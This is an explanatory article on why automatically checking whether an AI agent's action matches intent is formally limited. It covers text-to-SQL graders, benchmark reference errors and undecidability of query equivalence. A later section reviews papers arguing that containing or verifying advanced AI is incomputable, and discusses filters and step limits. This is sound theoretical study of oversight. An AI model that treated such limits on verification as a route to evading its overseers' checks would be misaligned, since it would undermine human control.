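# Formal Limits on Automatically Verifying That an Agent's Action Means What Was Intended

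## What a grader compares: intent, reference and action

An AI agent turns a person's request into something a computer can carry out, such as a database query, a change to a program, or a series of actions in some other system. When there are thousands of results, another program, called the grader, usually has to decide whether each one does what the person wanted. Researchers use graders to score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with stored answers. Companies also use them on live output. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, observe that commercial systems for turning questions into database queries often end with a language model that checks the query.

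A grader rarely has access to the *intent*, which is what the person making the request wanted, whether or not they stated it in full. Instead, it compares the agent's action with a *reference*, which is an answer, a query, a code change or a final state of the system that it treats as correct. The reliability of a match depends on how thorough the comparison is and how well the reference captures the intent, and either can fail without the other.

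Computer scientists understand the problem best for database queries, where "doing the same thing" has an exact definition. A relational database keeps its data in tables, each with named columns and any number of rows. A hospital might have one table with a row per patient and another with a row per examination. The *schema* specifies the tables, their columns, the kind of value each column holds, and rules that the data must obey. One common rule makes a column the primary key of its table, so no two rows may share a value in that column. A query, usually written in SQL, is an instruction for computing a new table from the stored ones. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query.

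### One request, two queries

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, discuss a request about hospital records from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The request is for the number of male patients who had tests between 1995 and 1997, then received a diagnosis of Behcet disease (an inflammatory disease of the blood vessels), and did not stay in hospital. A human annotator wrote the reference, which in text-to-SQL work also goes by the name *gold query*. A text-to-SQL system wrote the other query. In simplified form, they differ in one word:

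```
Reference:   SELECT COUNT(patient.id) ...
Generated:   SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id) ...

Both go on:  FROM examination JOIN patient
               ON examination.id = patient.id
             WHERE diagnosis = 'Behcet' AND sex = 'M'
               AND admission = '-'
               AND examination_date
                   BETWEEN '1995-01-01' AND '1997-12-31'
```

The JOIN pairs each examination with the patient who has the same id, and the WHERE conditions filter the pairs. The reference query counts the remaining pairs, so it counts examinations. The generated query counts each id only once, so it counts patients. Both return 2 on BIRD's test database.

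That agreement is an accident of the data. Suppose the hospital has two male patients, numbers 1 and 2, neither of them admitted, and these examinations:

| id | examination_date | diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1995-03-10 | Behcet |
| 2 | 1996-07-02 | Behcet |
| 1 | 1997-01-15 | Behcet |

Both queries return 2 without the last row. With it, the reference query returns 3 and the generated query still returns 2. The schema permits the last row because id is not a primary key of the examination table, and a patient may be examined more than once.

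"Correct" could mean three things here. The action could match the reference on this input, as it does on BIRD's test database. It could match the reference on every input, but the returning patient is a counterexample. Or the reference could match the intent, which no amount of data can determine.

Klopfenstein and colleagues regard the request as ambiguous. Someone studying the hospital's workload could want to count examinations, while someone interested in how many people had the disease would want to count patients. The wording, "how many male patients", seems to favour counting patients, in which case the reference query is wrong. Both queries also take the diagnosis from the examination's own row without checking that it came after the test, and comparing their results cannot expose this shared choice.

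In another BIRD example, the reference query is plainly wrong. The request is for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The annotator meant to exclude two codes for normal results but wrote the condition as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database system treats `'+-'` as false, so the reference excludes only the first code, while the generated query excludes both. The two queries again return the same answer on the test database.

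Ambiguity like that in the Behcet example also occurs outside medical databases. In *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) consider a request to list the names of all the people in a table. A system could return first and last names in two columns, first names alone, or both names joined into one piece of text. They use probabilities to describe how likely each query is as a reading of the request, given the schema, and several queries may tie for most likely. A benchmark with one gold query per request keeps only one of these readings.

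### When two queries are the same

Two queries are *equivalent* for a given schema if they return the same result on every database that the schema allows. For example, if the hospital's schema permitted only one examination per patient, the third row above would be illegal and the two simplified Behcet queries would be equivalent. A database on which two queries give different results is a *counterexample database*, and one is enough to disprove equivalence.

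One query is *contained* in another if, on every database, its answers are included in the other's. A query for all ids above 2 is contained in a query for all ids above 1. The reverse does not hold, because on a table whose only id is 2, the second query returns 2 and the first returns nothing. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other.

Both definitions depend on what counts as the same result. *Set semantics* ignores duplicate rows, while *bag semantics*, which SQL follows by default, counts them. For example, a query for the sex of each of the two patients returns M twice, but the same query with DISTINCT returns it once. Those two outputs are equal under set semantics but not under bag semantics. Row order can also matter when the query sorts its results.

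BIRD's grader compares results as sets of rows. This does not reconcile the Behcet queries, because each returns a single row containing a count, which the duplicates have already affected. Elsewhere it makes the grader more lenient, based on an assumption about intent. Renggli and colleagues point out that a grader that ignores duplicates treats the versions with and without DISTINCT as equally good readings of any request. That may be fair for "What ages do people have?", but it is not fair for a request where the repetitions carry information.

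No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two are equivalent, by a result in the theory of computation. Such a program would at least remove luck from grading, but without one, graders use substitutes.

### Three ways to grade

*Formal checking* uses logic to reason about many databases at once. Some checkers try to prove that two queries are equivalent on every database. A prover is *sound* if it never proves anything false, and *complete* if it proves everything true within its scope. Other checkers do *bounded checking*, which establishes only that two queries agree on all databases up to a fixed size. Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with queries for ids above 1 and ids above 2, on a table of at most one row. The checker writes *x* for the unknown id. The first query returns the row exactly when *x* > 1, and the second exactly when *x* > 2. The checker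 adds the condition that the results differ and passes the whole formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. The solver finds *x* = 2, which gives a counterexample database. If no value had worked, the checker would have moved on to tables of two rows. The checker can report that the queries are equivalent up to the bound, or that they differ, with a database that proves it. It gives no verdict if time runs out or a query contains a feature it cannot translate. Because the translation into logic is sometimes imprecise, Klopfenstein and colleagues also run both queries on each counterexample in a real database system before they accept it. For ordinary programs, a prover can check the code against a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, if someone has written one.

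*Testing* runs the action and compares what comes out. In text-to-SQL the standard measure is *execution accuracy*, the share of generated queries whose result matches the gold query's result on one test database. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, the paper that introduced BIRD, write it as

$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

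where $V_n$ is the result of the gold query for request *n*, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the generated query, and the indicator is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The verdict is pass or fail, and text-to-SQL benchmarks typically count a query that does not run as a failure. The two verdicts carry unequal weight. If the results differ, and neither query's output varies from run to run, the test database is itself a counterexample and the queries are not equivalent. If the results agree, they agree on that database.

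An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to judge whether an answer or action is correct. It can use the request and the schema as well as the queries, so it can assess intent directly, while a formal checker or a test can do so only through the reference. Developers can also have it apply a looser standard than equivalence. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls two queries "weakly equivalent" if they will most likely give the same results in practical use, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent with respect to the user's intent. The judge usually answers yes or no, and neither answer is guaranteed to be correct. The same model may answer differently on a second run or after a small change to its instructions, so Zeng and colleagues run theirs several times. A case can also be left undecided, as in a setup Liu and colleagues tried, which settles a case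 automatically only if three judges all agree.

### False accepts, false rejects and missing verdicts

A *false accept* occurs when the grader passes something wrong, and a *false reject* when it fails something right. Papers on the subject often call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they disagree on which is which. Zeng and colleagues give typical causes of these errors when the grader uses tests. A query that omits a required condition, such as a salary above 50,000, passes if everyone in the test data earns more than that. Two unrelated queries match if both return nothing. A right answer can fail because its columns are in a different order or its formatting differs slightly from the reference.

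Here, an answer is right if it matches the intent, so a stricter method can fail a right answer. Suppose the person with the Behcet request wanted a count of patients. The generated query is then right, and BIRD's test passes it. A formal checker finds the patient who came back, correctly reports that the two queries differ, and rejects the generated query. This false reject comes from the reference, since the checker's logic is sound. If the person wanted a count of examinations, the test's pass is a false accept, which the checker catches. A more exact comparison with the reference brings the grade closer to the intent only where the reference is already right.

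The remaining outcome is *no verdict*, which occurs when the grader times out, does not support the input, or abstains. Whoever computes the score must decide how to count these cases, and that decision is easy to overlook. Klopfenstein and colleagues apply their checker to queries that have already passed BIRD's test. Their algorithm returns the same empty result whether it finds no difference at any size up to the bound or runs out of time, so a query whose check times out keeps its earlier pass.

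### BIRD, Spider 2.0 and SWE-bench

Much of the evidence about graders comes from three benchmarks, which differ in what they store as the reference and how strictly they compare against it.

BIRD contains 12,751 pairs of a question and a gold query. Its 95 databases total 33.4 gigabytes and cover 37 professional fields. Eleven of them make up the development set, and another fifteen form a hidden test set. Many questions come with a sentence of background knowledge, for instance that only accounts of type "OWNER" qualify for loans. Li and colleagues had two annotators independently write SQL for each question, then ran both queries. If the results differed, experts worked with the annotators towards a consensus. Experts then chose the better query as the reference and adjusted any question whose query returned nothing. Li and colleagues argue that two skilled annotators are unlikely to reach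 the same wrong result on a large database. That is reasonable for slips, but less so for differences between queries that don't change the result on that database. For example, if each annotator had written one of the two Behcet queries, they would have agreed on the answer 2.

BIRD's maintainers have since revised the benchmark. According to their web page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, they decided in July 2023 that when several rows tie for first place, a query may either return one of them or account for the ties. They released a corrected development set in September 2023 and Mini-Dev, a smaller set of 500 examples, in June 2024.

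*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the work of a company's data department. It has 632 tasks over 213 databases, which average 744 columns each, compared with 54 in BIRD. Its grading rules are also more forgiving about form. If the answer is text, the grader looks for the expected words or numbers in it. If the answer is a table, it passes when it contains every column the annotators marked as essential, even if it has others. For example, a request for a report on the year-to-date performance of seven technology stocks names no columns, so the grader checks only the stock symbols and the percentage changes. The annotators can also store several acceptable answers and set the grader to ignore row order. When the task is to transform a database, the grader compares the tables in the agent's finished database with those in a stored one. Lei and colleagues report that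 their column rule greatly reduces false rejects without adding false accepts.

According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), an extension of the benchmark, each task originally came with a single gold query. As more teams submitted results, the maintainers found that many tasks have several valid queries with different correct results, and they have kept updating the grader in response. The set of tasks has also changed. The project's web page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, lists two SQL-only sets, Lite and Snow, with 547 tasks each, and a set of 68 data-transformation tasks that replaced the original 632-task setting in May 2025. A Spider 2.0 score therefore means little without the name of the set and a date.

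SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report problems ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). According to *SWE-bench* (2023), the benchmark's makers began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code.

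The grader runs tests on the agent's patch rather than comparing it with the reference solution, which is the original programmer's fix, or "gold patch". OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and pass after it. Tests in the second passed both before and after, and guard against damage to the rest of the program. The agent sees neither group, and its patch must pass every test in both. The tests therefore serve as the reference, and they cover only the inputs that the project's programmers thought to write down.

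In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen the tasks and published a subset of 500, SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure for coding models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, some for lack of network access and others because of incompatible software versions. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the subset, citing tests that reject working solutions and models that had seen the answers in training.

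## Theory: why no program can decide equivalence in general

A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

A yes/no problem is *decidable* if some program always finishes with the right answer, and *undecidable* otherwise. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a program H could decide this problem. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it stops, and stops if H outputs that it loops forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

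### A machine's run as a database

A first-order sentence is a statement about the rows of a database whose only logical words are "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", such as "every examination belongs to some patient". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in at least one finite structure (here, a database). *Database Theory* (Krötzsch, 2016) distinguishes this problem from checking a sentence on one given database, which a database system does whenever it runs a query.

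The proof uses Turing machines, which are minimal computers that can nevertheless compute whatever any program can. A Turing machine has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite list of instructions. Each instruction specifies, for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, what to write, where to move and which state to enter. Take a machine that starts in state A on a blank tape. In state A it writes 1, moves right and enters state B. In state B it writes 1 and stops. A table called Cell can record the whole run:

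| step | position | symbol | state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | A |
| 0 | 1 | blank | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | blank | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | stop |

The last column has an entry only where the head is. Two more tables, NextStep and NextPosition, list the step that follows each step and the cell to the right of each cell.

For any Turing machine, a programmer can mechanically write a first-order sentence that is true only in databases that record a complete run. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the sentence in four parts. One part puts the steps and cells in order, and another fixes the starting position. A third requires each step to follow from the one before by the machine's instructions, with all other cells unchanged. The last requires the machine to reach its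 stop state. In the example above, the condition for the instruction in state A is

$$\forall t,t',p\,\big[\mathrm{Cell}(t,p,\text{blank},A)\wedge \mathrm{NextStep}(t,t')\rightarrow \exists p',s\,\big(\mathrm{NextPosition}(p,p')\wedge \mathrm{Cell}(t',p,1,-)\wedge \mathrm{Cell}(t',p',s,B)\big)\big]$$

In words, if the machine is in state A with its head on a blank cell at step *t*, then at the next step that cell holds 1, the head is one cell to the right, and the machine is in state B.

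If the machine stops, its run is finite, and a database that records the run makes the sentence true. If the machine never stops, no database can make the sentence true, because every recorded step from step 0 has to match the machine's real run, which never reaches the stop state. So the sentence is true in some database exactly when the machine stops, and a program that could decide whether such a sentence is true in some database could also decide whether the machine stops. According to Krötzsch, the proof still works with a single two-column table, so a simple schema does not make the question decidable.

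The argument depends on databases being finite. Krötzsch gives a sentence that only an infinite database can satisfy. It requires a table R to pair everything with exactly one thing, never pair two things with the same thing, and leave something that nothing is paired with. The whole numbers satisfy it if R pairs each number with the next one, because nothing is paired with 0. A finite database cannot satisfy it, because pairing *n* things with *n* different things leaves none over.

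### From sentences to queries

Any first-order sentence φ can serve as the condition of a yes/no query, which returns one row if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Compare it with a query whose condition is never true:

```
Q:  SELECT 'yes' WHERE (φ, written with EXISTS and NOT EXISTS)
N:  SELECT 'yes' WHERE 1 = 0
```

N returns nothing on any database, so Q is equivalent to N exactly when φ is false on every database. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no program can decide whether this holds. Containment is undecidable for the same reason, since Q is contained in N only if Q never returns anything.

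Relational algebra, the set of table operations on which SQL is based, consists of selecting rows, choosing columns, joining, taking unions and subtracting one table from another. It can express exactly the first-order queries, and SQL includes all of its operations, so the result also covers SQL. The result holds whether or not the grader counts duplicates, because Q and N return at most one row. Renggli and colleagues call SQL equivalence undecidable, "or hard in the case of set semantics". The weaker term, "hard", is right only for restricted kinds of query, such as those that cannot express "not".

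All of these comparisons use the same query N, so the problem is undecidable even for a grader that only compares answers with N. It is also undecidable for more ordinary reference queries. An agent could take a correct query and attach a clause that adds a spurious row whenever the database records a complete run of some machine. Grading the result would require knowing whether the machine halts.

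### Rice's theorem for programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved the counterpart for programs in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as "returns a sorted list for every input", rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable.

The proof again uses the halting problem. Let P be the property, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. (If such a program has P, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) Some other program G has P. For any machine M and input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs M on *i* and then runs G on its own input. If M stops on *i*, the new program behaves like G and has P. If M never stops, the new program loops forever on every input and lacks P. A program that decided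 P could therefore be used to decide whether M stops on *i*.

Computing the same thing as the reference program is a property of this kind. So even when the reference program is fixed in advance, no grader can correctly decide, for every possible submission, whether it behaves the same way.

University of Washington's *Theory of Query Languages* (2012) compares queries with programs, describing any static analysis of relational queries (reasoning about them without running them) as undecidable, "much like Rice's" theorem. The parallel is loose. Whether a query returns anything on one particular database also depends only on what the query computes, but this is easy to find out because a first-order query always finishes. A program may never stop, so even its result on one particular input can be impossible to determine. Testing a program therefore requires a time limit, and a program that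 exceeds the limit might have finished if given longer.

### Which verdicts a program can confirm

Even when equivalence is undecidable, a program may still be able to confirm one of the two verdicts. For queries, it can confirm that they differ. The program goes through all finite databases in order of size, runs both queries on each, and stops at the first disagreement. If the queries differ on any finite database, the program finds a difference after finitely many steps. If they are equivalent, it runs forever, and an observer can't tell at any point whether it is about to find a difference.

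No program can confirm every true equivalence. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for a difference, and one of the two would eventually finish for every pair of queries. Equivalence would then be decidable, which it is not. So any proof system that proves nothing false, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true equivalences between queries without a proof. Krötzsch points out that this is unusual. In ordinary first-order logic, which allows infinite structures, a program can list all the sentences that are always true, but no program can do this when only finite databases are considered.

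No general method can confirm that two arbitrary programs are equivalent, and none can confirm that they differ. For any machine M and input *i*, there is a program P that ignores its own input, runs M on *i*, and then stops. P differs from a program that stops immediately exactly when M runs forever on *i*, and is equivalent to one that always loops under the same condition. A general method for confirming either differences or equivalences could therefore confirm that a machine never stops. Since running a machine confirms that it stops if it does, either method would solve the halting problem. If two programs are known to stop on every input, then, as with queries, trying one input after another will eventually expose any difference.

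### What follows for graders

Assume for the moment that the reference matches the intent, so that a right answer is one equivalent to the reference.

A grader that always gives a verdict is wrong about infinitely many pairs of queries. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of those pairs with the correct verdicts would repair it, and the repaired grader would decide equivalence, which no program can do. This argument holds even if nobody knows what is on the list. The result applies to LLM judges as well as solvers, because both are programs. The errors may all be false accepts, as with a grader that accepts every pair, or all false rejects, as with one that rejects every pair.

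A grader that is never wrong must leave infinitely many pairs undecided, as the same repair shows. Given enough time, the search through all databases settles every pair that differs, so the infinitely many pairs that no amount of time can settle are all equivalent. This means that the answers a grader cannot avoid leaving undecided are right answers. Under a time limit, some wrong answers will go undecided too.

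There is also no computable formula that takes the combined length of two queries and gives a number of rows large enough to expose any difference between them. If there were, a grader could decide equivalence by trying all databases up to that size. Only finitely many would need trying, because renaming values that the queries do not mention does not affect whether two first-order queries agree. Since equivalence is undecidable, bounded checking must miss the difference between some pairs of queries, whatever computable rule sets the bound.

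Some of these sizes are known. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a five-state Turing machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. It takes 47,176,870 steps to stop on a blank tape. Its tape has two symbols, so ten instructions describe it. The query for a complete run of this machine would be fairly short, but it would return nothing on any database with fewer than 47 million rows, since each step needs at least one row. A six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 takes more than 10^36534 steps.

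### How far the argument reaches

Kropitz's machine also shows how strict the definition of equivalence is. The query for its complete run returns nothing on any database that anyone could ever store, yet it is not equivalent to the query that always returns nothing. A grader that accepted the two as equivalent would be wrong by the definition, but the error would do no harm in any hospital.

The theorem also does not show how often hard pairs occur. The queries in its proof describe Turing machines, and people who ask about patients or sales seldom need anything similar. In *SeQLean*, Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) accept that no function can prove every true equivalence and aim to succeed on a large fraction of the cases met in practice. SeQLean translates SQL into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and tries a range of automatic proof methods.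 If they all fail, either the queries differ or the methods are too weak. To help tell which, the system also generates many small random databases and looks for one on which the queries give different results.

How often such methods succeed is a matter for experiment. For some restricted query languages, equivalence is decidable outright.

An agent can also do part of the grader's work by submitting a proof with its answer. The search for a proof may never end, but checking a finished proof always does, because it only requires verifying each step. SeQLean can similarly check a counterexample database that a person or a language model proposes. The grader could reject any answer that came without a valid proof. Some correct answers would then fail, since any given proof system leaves some true equivalences unprovable. But the agent chooses which query to write, so if one version is hard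 to prove correct, it can look for another. The theorem covers all pairs of queries, including those no sensible agent would choose.

### Applications to AI alignment and containment

Several papers use the same mathematics to argue about whether people can keep advanced AI systems safe. In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine far more intelligent than any human. They define a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any Turing machine T and input I, they construct a program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then carries out a harmful action. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so computing Harm would solve the halting problem. They define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act, so they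 conclude that containment is incomputable.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition, which requires the strategy to permit everything harmless as well as block everything harmful. A strategy that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe fails the definition because it also blocks some harmless behaviour, but it lets no harm through as long as its proofs are sound and its description of harm is right. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this trade-off, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. That may be true, but it is an engineering judgement and does not follow from the theorem.

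In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, whether an arbitrary system satisfies the judge on every input is undecidable. Melo and colleagues stress that this result concerns arbitrary systems. Developers can still assemble infinitely many systems from a finite set of components and operations that have been proved acceptable, and those systems inherit the proof. Melo and colleagues see this as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who advocate building AI from components with proven safety properties.

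The simplest construction that Melo and colleagues propose is a filter. The judge examines each output of a model that always stops, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by design, but it needs extra computation and gives some useless answers. A language model stops after a fixed number of words, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop, and a judge of single outputs does not cover the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit, such as a global step counter, that forces the whole system to stop.

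However, guaranteeing that programs stop is not enough to make their equivalence decidable. First-order queries always stop, yet their equivalence is undecidable. They are a counterexample to the claim by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint of the same work, that making halting decidable also makes a system's other non-trivial properties decidable. The neural network in the paper is decidable because its input is fixed at *L* bits, so a checker can in principle try all 2^*L* inputs. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that decidability does not make a system aligned, and only makes it possible to find out whether it is.

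Gumbau Mezquita makes a related objection using Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Exhaustive search can determine whether a property holds in one fixed, finite configuration, though it may take impractically long, as it would for chess. But the theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every property, whether it holds in all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking one configuration is not enough even for a company that deploys one system on known hardware, because a system that can rewrite itself may move to a different configuration. Gumbau Mezquita therefore concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

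No algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether the next revision preserves safety, but for some systems this is easy to prove. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 on every input, and each revision outputs a number one higher than the last. Its behaviour changes with every revision, but a one-line proof shows that its output will always be positive. A self-modifying system could likewise adopt only revisions that come with a proof that they preserve safety.

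The behaviour of a single system can still be undecidable if the system is general enough. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether a program that can run any other program will stop. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue similarly that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. This rules out a complete forecast of such a system's behaviour, but a filter or a step limit can still guarantee a particular property without any forecast.

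### Intent that nobody has written down

These theorems are all about formal objects: two queries, a program and a property, or a system and a judge function. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge function. Text-to-SQL graders have the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Renggli and colleagues give the example of a request for the first names of inactive people. The table has a column called `active`, which can hold T for true, F for false or S for suspended. One query selects everyone whose value is not T, and another selects everyone whose value is F. A formal checker can prove that the two are not equivalent, because only the first includes suspended people. The right query depends on whether the person asking regards suspended people as inactive. If the schema says only that the column holds one character, even a human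 expert cannot tell how to write the condition without looking at the data.

Gadgil and colleagues face this problem because SeQLean is meant for live requests that have no gold query. Without a translation known to be correct, they write, they cannot prove "or even state, what correctness means". They instead have a language model translate the request more than once, ideally in different styles, and try to prove the translations equivalent. They regard agreement as strong evidence, arguing that two wrong translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way. This is plausible for slips such as a missing condition, but less so for a misreading, which both translations can share. If the model takes "inactive" to include suspended people, it may do so in both styles, and there will then be a valid proof that two queries are equivalent even though both answer a different question from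 the one the person meant.

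## Theory: restricted languages in which equivalence can be decided

The undecidability proof relies on queries that can express "not", which many everyday queries don't use. A *conjunctive query* only selects, joins and projects. In SQL, it is a single SELECT-FROM-WHERE block whose conditions are equalities linked by AND. Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, gave a method that always decides whether two conjunctive queries are equivalent, provided that duplicate rows are ignored.

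### Using one query as the other's test database

Suppose a table called Refers records which doctors refer patients to which colleagues. Query A returns doctors who refer patients to a colleague who refers patients back to them. Query B returns doctors who refer patients to a colleague who refers patients to anyone.

```
A:  SELECT r.sender FROM Refers r, Refers s
    WHERE r.receiver = s.sender AND s.receiver = r.sender

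B:  SELECT r.sender FROM Refers r, Refers s
    WHERE r.receiver = s.sender

In shorthand:
A(x):  Refers(x, y), Refers(y, x)
B(x):  Refers(x, u), Refers(u, v)
```

In the shorthand, each item on the right is an *atom*, which requires a row in the table. A letter that appears twice stands for the same value in both places. The query returns x.

To test whether A is contained in B, we "freeze" A by treating its letters as ordinary values. Its two atoms become a database with two rows, (x, y) and (y, x). Running B on this database returns x, with u = y and v = x, which is enough to prove that A is contained in B. For the other direction, we freeze B, which gives the rows (x, u) and (u, v). Query A would return x only if there were also a row (u, x), and there isn't one. This database is therefore a counterexample, which shows that B is not contained in A.

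Testing B on frozen A is enough because a successful run produces a *homomorphism*, a map from B's letters to A's that turns every atom of B into an atom of A and keeps the returned letter the same. Here the map is u = y, v = x. In any real database where A returns Dr Lee because Lee refers to Dr Cruz and Cruz refers to Lee, the same map gives u = Cruz and v = Lee, so B returns Lee too. If there is no homomorphism, B does not return x on frozen A, although A always does.

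Equivalence takes two runs, one in each direction. Suppose an agent writes B with an unnecessary extra join:

```
C(x):  Refers(x, u), Refers(u, v), Refers(x, w)
```

On frozen B, C returns x with w = u. On frozen C, B also returns x. The two queries are therefore equivalent, even though one joins three copies of the table and the other joins two.

No computable bound on database size is large enough to expose every difference between SQL queries in general. But if two conjunctive queries differ under set semantics, they differ on some database with no more rows than one of the queries has atoms, so finding no difference up to that size proves them equivalent. If the schema declares a primary key, the frozen database, built by turning each of a query's atoms into a row and its variables into constants, may contain two rows that share a key but differ elsewhere. The checker must then first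 merge the values that the key forces to be equal, a procedure known as the chase.

Chandra and Merlin also showed that every conjunctive query has a smallest equivalent version, unique except for the names of its variables. Their example has nine atoms, which require each of three values to be paired with each of three others in a table R. Trying every combination would take about *n*⁶ steps for *n* possible values. But a single row (a, b) satisfies all nine atoms if the first three values are all a and the others are all b, so the query is true whenever R has at least one row.

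### How hard the test is

Finding a homomorphism is *NP-complete*. A program can check a proposed one quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard search problems quickly. Chandra and Merlin prove this using graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network one of *c* colours so that linked points always differ. They write one query that describes *c* points all linked to each other, and a second that describes the same points plus a separate network. The two queries are equivalent exactly when the network can be coloured, because a homomorphism from the second to the first assigns each point a colour.

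The difficulty grows with the size of the queries, which are usually short. With five atoms in each query, there are at most 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to match one query's atoms to the other's. Chaudhuri and Vardi (1993), in *Optimization of Real Conjunctive Queries*, call the NP-completeness result "somewhat misleading" for this reason and consider the test practical for many real queries.

Under set semantics, the method extends to several larger languages. A union of conjunctive queries is contained in another union exactly when each query in the first is contained in some query in the second. Equivalence and containment are still NP-complete.

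Comparisons such as < and ≤ make the test harder, because a single homomorphism may no longer be enough. Give each doctor a number, and consider a query D that returns "yes" if some doctor refers to a colleague whose number is at least as high. Whenever two doctors refer to each other, D must return "yes", since one of their numbers is at least as high as the other. But which of the two referrals satisfies D depends on the numbers. The test has to collect all the homomorphisms μ₁, …, μₖ from the containing query to the contained one, and check that the contained query's comparisons always make at least one of them work. *Semi-interval Comparison Constraints* writes this condition as

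$$\beta_2 \Rightarrow \mu_1(\beta_1)\vee\cdots\vee\mu_k(\beta_1)$$

where β₂ stands for the comparisons in the contained query and β₁ for those in the containing one. In the example, β₂ is empty and the right-hand side is "*x* ≤ *y* or *y* ≤ *x*", which is always true. According to *Semi-interval Comparison Constraints in Query Containment* (2025), the problem is complete for a class called Π₂ᵖ. Problems in this class have the form "for every choice of one thing, there is a choice of another", here for every ordering of the values, a homomorphism. Computer scientists believe that they are harder than NP.

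The condition ≠ has the same effect. So does a limited form of negation that only requires a particular row to be absent from a stored table, as long as the tables have a fixed maximum number of columns. This form of negation is much weaker than SQL's NOT EXISTS, which can enclose a whole query containing further negations.

### What duplicates change

SQL counts duplicates unless the query removes them. Take a table R with a column a, and compare these queries:

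```
SELECT a FROM R

SELECT r.a FROM R r, R s WHERE r.a = s.a
```

Under set semantics the two queries are equivalent, since every row matches at least itself. But if a value occurs in two rows, the first query returns it twice and the second four times, because each row matches both itself and the other.

Chaudhuri and Vardi found that under bag semantics two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables and the order of their atoms. This theorem applies when stored tables may contain duplicate rows. If they may not, the checker first deletes exact repeats of atoms and then makes the same comparison. Neither version takes keys into account. If a is the primary key of R, no value of a can occur twice, and the two queries above agree again. The 1993 paper was an extended abstract whose full version never appeared, but Chirkova (2013),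 in *Combined-Semantics Equivalence Is Decidable For a Practical Class of Conjunctive Queries*, notes that later results by Sara Cohen confirm the equivalence tests.

Equivalence is therefore probably easier to decide when duplicates count. Matching two queries up to renaming is as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape, which is in NP but not known to be NP-complete. But fewer queries are equivalent when duplicates count. For example, query C, with its unnecessary join, is no longer equivalent to B.

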